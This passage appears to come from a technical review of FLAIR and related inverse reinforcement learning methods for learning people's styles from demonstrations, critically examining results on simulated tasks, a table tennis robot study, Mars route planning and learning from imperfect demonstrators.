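DMSRD, FLAIR's first version, had a much better return than FLAIR on the lander (−2,405.5 compared with −6,346.6). Jayanthi and colleagues reported an improvement over the best baseline of 76% for DMSRD and 14% for FLAIR.

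Different baselines account for part of the gap between the two percentages. In the workshop paper, DMSRD's best competitor was MSRD, with a return of −9,895.3. In the FLAIR paper, the best competitor was AIRL, whose return had risen from −11,546.0 to −7,418.1. The earlier AIRL figure may be a misprint, because the workshop paper's table also lists −11,546.0 as AIRL's log likelihood on the pendulum. Against the later AIRL result, DMSRD's improvement would be 68%, still far more than FLAIR's.

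DMSRD landed better but imitated the demonstrations less closely, with a KL divergence on the lander of 79.9, worse than both baselines (though not significantly). FLAIR's was 67.2, better than both. This fits FLAIR's design, which chooses mixtures for their resemblance to the demonstration without checking whether they land safely. But FLAIR also had more prototypes on the lander, 5.3 instead of about three, and it mixed actions and timed its reward updates differently. The two papers do not show which of these changes lowered the divergence.

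The two papers give identical pendulum figures for return, KL divergence, log likelihood and task reward correlation. The figures probably come from the same runs, and if so, they can't show whether FLAIR improved on DMSRD.

### What the 78% saving counts

The other main result is that FLAIR needs 78% fewer episodes to model a demonstration. Chen and colleagues counted how many episodes AIRL and MSRD needed to reach the same log likelihood as FLAIR's mixture search. The search used 77% fewer episodes than AIRL and 79% fewer than MSRD. The comparison leaves out three of AIRL's ten policies and four of MSRD's because they had not reached that likelihood after 10,000 episodes, so the 78% figure, if anything, understates the reduction.

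But the figure covers only the search for a mixture of existing prototypes. It excludes training those prototypes and updating FLAIR's rewards and policies after each demonstration. On the pendulum, the updates take at least 4,000 episodes, so together with a full search they use as many as AIRL needs to train a new policy. On the other tasks, the updates need only about 1,000 episodes, while training a new policy takes 10,000 for the lander and 18,000 for the walker.

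The updates can run after the new user has a working policy. So 78% is a reasonable estimate of how much less time a new user would wait when a mixture fits, but not of how much less computing FLAIR does overall.

Using a mixture instead of training a new policy is only worthwhile if FLAIR does so in the right cases. For the pendulum, Chen and colleagues tested how well a mixture's KL divergence predicts whether a newly trained policy would fit a demonstration better. They compared pairs of demonstrations, the first fit better by a mixture and the second by a new policy. The mixture's divergence was lower for the first in 92% of pairs, so a threshold on the divergence is a good guide to when to accept a mixture on this task.

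### One hundred demonstrations

Chen and colleagues tested FLAIR on a longer series of 100 demonstrations per task, generated from five base policies and 95 random mixtures of them. FLAIR ended up with 17 prototypes for the pendulum, 10 for the lander and 6 for the walker. Returns were about as good as with ten demonstrations, or better.

The paper presents this as evidence that the number of prototypes grows more slowly than the number of users, but the data made that result almost inevitable. Every demonstration was either one of five policies or a mixture of them, which is the form FLAIR assumes, so five accurate prototypes would have been enough for all 100. On the pendulum, FLAIR created more than three times that many. The number also varies between runs. In an earlier test of the same kind on DMSRD, Jayanthi and colleagues got five prototypes in one trial and nine in the other. Real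 users might keep bringing strokes that no mixture can reproduce, and this test does not measure how fast the number of prototypes would grow in that case.

As demonstrations accumulated, the task reward correlated slightly less with the true reward, and the KL divergence got slightly worse. Chen and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses what it learned earlier as it trains on new data. They trace the problem to AIRL, whose reward keeps changing as the policy changes.

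Jayanthi and colleagues reported that DMSRD's correlation on the pendulum fell from 0.953 after ten demonstrations to 0.889 after 100, and took this as a sign that the method limits forgetting. That is reasonable because the reward remained fairly accurate, but it is also reasonable to emphasize that the reward got worse. Shifts in DMSRD's reward are a plausible but untested explanation for the decline. Researchers could test it by repeating the series with a method whose reward does not shift, such as f-IRL, and checking whether the decline disappears.

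The test also did not show how much early users' robots change as later users add demonstrations, because the plots give FLAIR's returns as each demonstration arrives. Finding out whether the third user's robot still plays that user's stroke after 97 more people have taught it would require testing the early mixtures again at the end.

### The table tennis study

For the robot study, Chen and colleagues first trained four prototype policies by imitation, without learning a reward. One student, who knew the robot arm but had never taught it table tennis, guided it by hand through four strokes: push, slice, topspin and lob. He recorded each stroke five times, and the team kept the recording that worked best when the robot replayed it. Each policy learned to copy the recorded actions, then trained on replays of the recording, and finally practised returning to the recorded path whenever it drifted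 away.

The researchers then recruited 28 other college students. Each learned the four strokes, practised a preferred stroke and recorded it five times. The researchers had prepared 20 mixtures of the four prototypes, and for each participant they picked the mixtures with the lowest and highest KL divergence from that participant's recordings.

The baseline policy was trained from scratch on the participant's own recordings, with the same imitation procedure as the prototypes and a budget of 20 episodes on the robot. Chen and colleagues had also tried AIRL, but it did not produce a meaningful policy in 20 episodes. The budget matched the 20 mixtures, although FLAIR could reuse them for everyone, while training from scratch needed new episodes for each person.

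At a second session, participants watched the robot play four strokes with each of their three policies, in random order. After every stroke, they answered ten questions on a five-point scale, four about whether the robot did the task and six about whether it played in their style. For each policy, total scores could range from 16 to 80 for the task and from 24 to 120 for style.

| Policy | Task score | Style score |
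|---|---|---|
| Closest mixture | 66.9 | 96.6 |
| Trained from scratch | 56.6 | 90.0 |
| Least close mixture | 59.5 | 70.3 |

The clearest result is that people rated the closest mixture about 1.1 points per question higher on style similarity than the least close one (t(27) = 5.88). They evidently saw the resemblance, which a low KL divergence did not guarantee.

The closest mixture also beat training from scratch on the task score, by about 0.6 points per question (t(27) = 5.06). This score measures participants' opinions of the robot's play, not how many balls it returned. Several participants called the policies trained from scratch "jerky" or "noisy", and one asked to give the closest mixture "a star on top of the score 5".

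FLAIR's advantage in style over training from scratch is much less certain. It was about 0.3 points per question (t(27) = 1.93, p = 0.032). That p-value is one-tailed, so it counts only differences in FLAIR's favour. The two-tailed value is about 0.064, which is not significant at the 5% level. *Scalable Lifelong Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstrations*, an October 2022 workshop version by Chen, Jayanthi and colleagues, reported slightly different averages and claimed a significant advantage over training from scratch only on the task score.

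Part of FLAIR's advantage may come from the quality of the prototypes rather than from mixing them. Each prototype was trained on the best of five recordings until it stopped improving, whereas the policies trained from scratch had only 20 episodes. Even the mixture that matched the participant's stroke least closely had a higher average task score than the policies trained from scratch. A comparison with the single prototype closest to each participant's stroke would have been useful. Participants chose their preferred stroke just after learning the same four strokes that the prototypes play, so an unmixed prototype might have satisfied many of them.

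The study also did not run FLAIR's lifelong loop. It did not test demonstrations against a threshold, turn them into new prototypes or use them to update rewards. A participant whose stroke was unlike all four prototypes got the nearest of the 20 mixtures, whereas the full algorithm would have trained a new policy with AIRL. AIRL made no progress in 20 episodes on the real arm, so that step would probably have needed a simulator, much more practice or an initial policy trained by imitation.

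## Work that used or criticised FLAIR, 2023 to 2026

FLAIR has to run the task repeatedly to test every mixture and train every new policy, which isn't possible with a rover on Mars or a robot in an operating theatre. In *DROID* (2023), Jayanthi, Chen and colleagues, including four of FLAIR's six authors, tried to learn people's styles from recordings alone.

### Splitting the policy as well as the reward

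DROID keeps MSRD's division of the reward into shared and personal parts, but replaces AIRL with AVRIL, an earlier method that learns without running the task. AVRIL learns a reward together with a function $Q(s,a)$, which estimates the robot's expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following its policy from then on. The robot takes the action with the highest $Q$, so learning $Q$ also gives it a policy. Training gives demonstrated actions a high $Q$ and keeps the reward for each step close to $Q(s,a)-\gamma Q(s',a')$, so that the reward and $Q$ are consistent.

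DROID splits both functions for each style $i$:

$$R_i=R_{\text{Task}}+R_{\text{S-}i},\qquad Q_i=Q_{\text{Task}}+Q_{\text{S-}i}$$

Like MSRD, DROID penalises the size of $R_{\text{S-}i}$, but it also penalises the size of $Q_{\text{S-}i}$. MSRD's separate policies can make up for scarce demonstrations through practice. Without practice, a separate policy would have only one person's few demonstrations to learn from, whereas $Q_{\text{Task}}$ learns from everyone's.

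A robot that learns offline also can't try an unfamiliar action to find out whether it is bad. DROID therefore keeps the rewards of all available actions near a default value and separately raises the rewards of the actions people chose. This requires going through every available action, which is feasible for waypoints on a map but not for the continuous joint movements of a table tennis robot.

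### Planning routes on Mars

Planners at NASA draw the Curiosity rover's route as a series of waypoints. The DROID team, which included researchers from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, compiled paths that 37 planners had designed for 154 Martian days, each with a start, a midpoint and a goal. The team trained DROID on 117 days and held back one day per planner for testing. It treated each planner's paths as a separate style, although it had only two to five days of data per planner.

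The evidence that the planners had different styles is weak. A test on nine features of the routes, such as roughness and pitch, found significant differences in seven of the 666 possible pairs of planners, and five of those seven pairs involved the same person. Each planner had so few paths that the test could easily have missed real differences, but the planners also faced different terrain, which Jayanthi and colleagues acknowledge as another source of variation.

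The table gives the results on the held-out days. Lower is better on all three measures.

| Measure | DROID | Best other method |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the goal at the end | 0.277 | 2.755 |
| Distance between the two routes | 6.144 | 7.791 |
| Distance from the planner's waypoint | 6.407 | 6.082 |

DROID's paths ended 90% closer to the goal than the best competitor's, but the state includes the target's location, so a rule that always ended the path there would have zero error on this measure. The 21% improvement in how closely the routes matched is better evidence that DROID learned how planners drive. DROID placed the waypoint no better than the best competitor did.

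DROID's behaviour was 29% closer to unseen demonstrations than the best competitor's in the cart-and-pole simulation, and 17% closer in Lunar Lander. Its learned rewards were less dependable. On the cart, new policies trained on DROID's reward had the best KL divergence and log likelihood of the six methods compared, but the worst scores on both measures of distance between paths.

Georgia Tech's summary of Chen's thesis presents DROID, the offline method, as an extension of FLAIR, the lifelong one. Technically, DROID is closer to MSRD, and it loses much of what FLAIR had gained. It needs to know the number of styles in advance and which style each demonstration belongs to. In the Mars application, the planner's identity serves as the style label, so no extra labelling is needed, but two planners with the same habits would still count as two styles. Jayanthi and colleagues suggest that future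 work could address these limits with clustering or FLAIR's way of inferring styles. They also assume that a planner's preferences never change.

### When the demonstrators are not very good

In 2020, Chen wrote that methods for learning from demonstration make the "almost universal" assumptions that people perform the task nearly as well as possible and that they all perform it the same way. MSRD and FLAIR allow people to perform the task in different ways, but still assume that they perform it nearly as well as possible.

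FLAIR's KL check doesn't measure success, so a policy that copies a player's habit of hitting the net counts as a good fit. Mistakes that several people share could do more damage, because FLAIR can learn a common error, such as a late swing, as part of the task reward as easily as it can a common habit. Chen and colleagues discuss unrepresentative early users as a limitation, but they consider only those users' style.

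The clearest criticism on this point comes from Chen's own group. In *Better Than Diverse Demonstrators*, Xue, Chen and Gombolay (2025) argue that MSRD and FLAIR can do no better than their demonstrators, and that with poor demonstrations the learned rewards will "diverge substantially from the true latent reward function". Their experiments include MSRD but not FLAIR. The argument should still apply to FLAIR because it trains its rewards with MSRD, but nobody has measured how badly it is affected.

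### Learning from deliberate mistakes

Xue and colleagues' remedy, REPRESENT, starts from Self-Supervised Reward Regression (SSRR), which Chen, Paleja and Gombolay published in 2020. SSRR relies on the fact that even a mediocre policy usually gets worse when its actions become more random. Making it worse on purpose therefore produces examples whose relative quality is known, without anyone having to rank them. REPRESENT works as follows:

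1. For each style, learn a first reward and policy from the poor demonstrations, using a variant of AIRL.
2. Add random noise to the policy's actions at several levels, run the noisy policies, and score the trajectories with the first reward.
3. Fit an S-shaped curve $\sigma(\eta)$ that gives the typical score at each noise level $\eta$.
4. Train a new task reward and new strategy rewards so that each trajectory's total matches the curve.
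5. Train a policy on the new rewards.

Suppose the fitted curve falls from 10 with no noise to 6 at medium noise and 2 at full noise. The unreliable first reward gives one medium-noise trajectory 7.5, but step 4 trains the new reward towards 6 instead. Over many trajectories, the new reward learns what separates better attempts from worse ones, and a policy trained on it can keep improving beyond the demonstrator's performance.

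However, adding noise reveals only the mistakes that randomness makes worse. If a player consistently aims too low, every noisy copy starts from the same bad aim, so the curve still peaks there. The method works best when a demonstrator is heading in the right direction but has not got very far.

### The missing weight

Step 4 minimises a weighted sum of three losses. The first is the squared distance from the curve, and the second is MSRD's penalty on the strategy rewards. The third is BCD, which Xue and colleagues credit to FLAIR. They print it as

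$$L_{\text{BCD}}(i)=\sum_{m}\Big(e^{R_i(\tau_i)}-e^{R_i(\tau_m)}\Big)^2$$

where $R_i(\tau)$ is the total reward that style $i$'s network gives trajectory $\tau$. In FLAIR's version, a mixture weight multiplies the exponential for the pure demonstration. Without it, the loss is smallest when style $i$'s reward scores every style's demonstrations equally, which is the opposite of what BCD is for.

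The repair is simple. REPRESENT knows the labels, so each demonstration has a weight of 1 on its own style and 0 on the others. With those weights, FLAIR's formula becomes

$$L_{\text{BCD}}(i)=\sum_{m\ne i}e^{2R_i(\tau_m)}$$

which pushes the scores of other styles' demonstrations down, as the paper's text describes. The printed formula also applies BCD to the combined reward, whereas FLAIR applies it to the strategy reward alone. That matters because pushing down a combined reward could also push down the task reward, which a good topspin and a good slice should both earn.

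The formula may be a misprint. On the Hopper task, removing BCD lowered the return from 2,893 to 2,000 for one style and from 1,316 to 1,214 for the other, so whatever the code computes seems to help. BCD had also improved returns in FLAIR's own test on the pendulum, but each test covers only one task.

### How far REPRESENT beats its teachers

Xue and colleagues used DIAYN to train two styles per task, as in the FLAIR experiments, but stopped the training early to produce mediocre demonstrators. The table gives the average return over five trials. HalfCheetah is a simulated two-legged runner.

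| Task and style | Demonstrator | MSRD | SSRR | REPRESENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, first | 1,198 | 1,149 | 1,188 | 1,316 |
| Hopper, second | 1,588 | 1,443 | 1,563 | 2,893 |
| HalfCheetah, first | 1,243 | 1,201 | −256 | 3,930 |
| HalfCheetah, second | 1,173 | 1,410 | 2,014 | 3,861 |
| Double pendulum, first | 862 | 30 | 9,290 | 9,351 |
| Double pendulum, second | 1,218 | 30 | 9,315 | 9,350 |

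MSRD did about as well as its demonstrators on the first two tasks, consistent with the criticism, but failed completely on the third. REPRESENT beat the demonstrators on all three, although SSRR did nearly as well on the pendulum without sharing anything between styles. REPRESENT's task reward was also far more accurate than MSRD's, with a correlation with the true reward of 0.949 on Hopper, compared with 0.551 for MSRD.

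It is less clear whether the policies kept their styles. Xue and colleagues used two metrics, correlation with the true reward and return, and both concern how well the robot does the task. On the pendulum, the policies for the two styles and the policy for the task reward alone all scored within 0.05 of one another. These policies may have balanced the poles in the same way.

Adding a third style to HalfCheetah cut the first style's return from 3,930 to 2,279 and the second's from 3,861 to 3,221, although their demonstrators were no worse than before. Xue and colleagues call the three-style results promising because all three policies still beat their demonstrators. But FLAIR usually ended up with more than three prototypes, and a method whose returns drop this much at three styles may not work well with many more.

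REPRESENT's only test with human data used a simulated kitchen, in which the experimenters steered a robot arm by keyboard to move a kettle to a burner. They used two styles, pushing the kettle's body and holding its handle. REPRESENT's policies for these styles improved on the demonstrations by only 1% and 3%. The policy for the task reward alone improved on them by 13% and 39%, so most of the improvement came from dropping the style. REPRESENT also needs labels, and the paper suggests using FLAIR to infer them.

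### Telling a preference from a mistake

Researchers outside Georgia Tech have approached the problem by estimating how good each person is. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, describe a method called IRLEED, which gives demonstrator $i$ the reward and policy

$$r_i=r+\epsilon_i,\qquad \pi_i(a\mid s)\propto e^{\beta_i Q_i(s,a)}$$

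Here $r$ is the true reward, $\epsilon_i$ is the person's misunderstanding of it, and $Q_i$ is the expected return under $r_i$. $\beta_i$ measures how reliably the person picks good actions. A $\beta$ of 1 gives the usual maximum-entropy behaviour. Someone with a $\beta$ of 3 picks an action about 20 times as often as an alternative whose $Q_i$ is lower by 1. IRLEED estimates all these quantities together and gives people with a high $\beta$ more influence on the estimate of $r$.

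IRLEED's first equation is almost the same as MSRD's, and both methods penalise the size of the personal term. But MSRD treats that term as a preference and trains the robot to respect it, while IRLEED treats it as an error and discards it. We can't tell from a recording which is right, because a player who always returns the ball to the left corner might like that corner or might be unable to reach the other one.

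IRLEED worked well in simulation. On Lunar Lander, with three demonstrators who were both erratic and biased, its policy scored 28% more than the best demonstrator, while the same learning algorithm without the expertise model scored 32% less. IRLEED is not guaranteed to find the true reward, because different combinations of $r$ and $\epsilon_i$ can explain the same behaviour. It also requires a record of who gave each demonstration.

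Beliaev and Pedarsani place MSRD and FLAIR among methods that assume all demonstrations are optimal, which is fair. Their claim that SSRR requires explicit knowledge of the environment's dynamics seems too strong. SSRR has to run noisy policies in the environment, but it doesn't need a model of the dynamics, and the online version of their own method, IRLEED, also runs policies there. They did not test any of Chen's methods.

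Expertise estimates can go wrong if nobody is an expert. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, point out that methods that rely on such estimates tend to give high rewards to common behaviour, even when it is a mistake. Their method instead requires an upper limit on how far each demonstrator falls short of the best possible return. It keeps only the rewards that satisfy every limit, so adding a demonstrator can narrow the set of possible rewards but never widen it.

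Kim and colleagues prove that in some cases their method's error can become arbitrarily small while an expertise-based estimator stays wrong by a fixed amount. The proof fixes the estimator's $\beta$ values in advance, whereas IRLEED learns them along with the bias terms, so the result does not directly apply to IRLEED. Their method also depends on someone supplying correct limits, because a limit that is too strict can rule out the true reward.

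Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Imitating the Imperfect*, try to avoid such limits. In their model, every step in a recording comes from either an optimal policy or a poor one, and a person's expertise is the share of their steps that come from the optimal one. Their method trains a classifier to predict who produced each step, and uses the differences between people to work out which steps are good. It needs at least one answer from an expert to identify which of the two groups of steps is the good one.

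By "heterogeneous" demonstrators, Pan and colleagues mean people who differ in skill, not in style. Their model has a single optimal policy for everyone, so if that policy plays topspin, a player with a flawless slice would count as a beginner.
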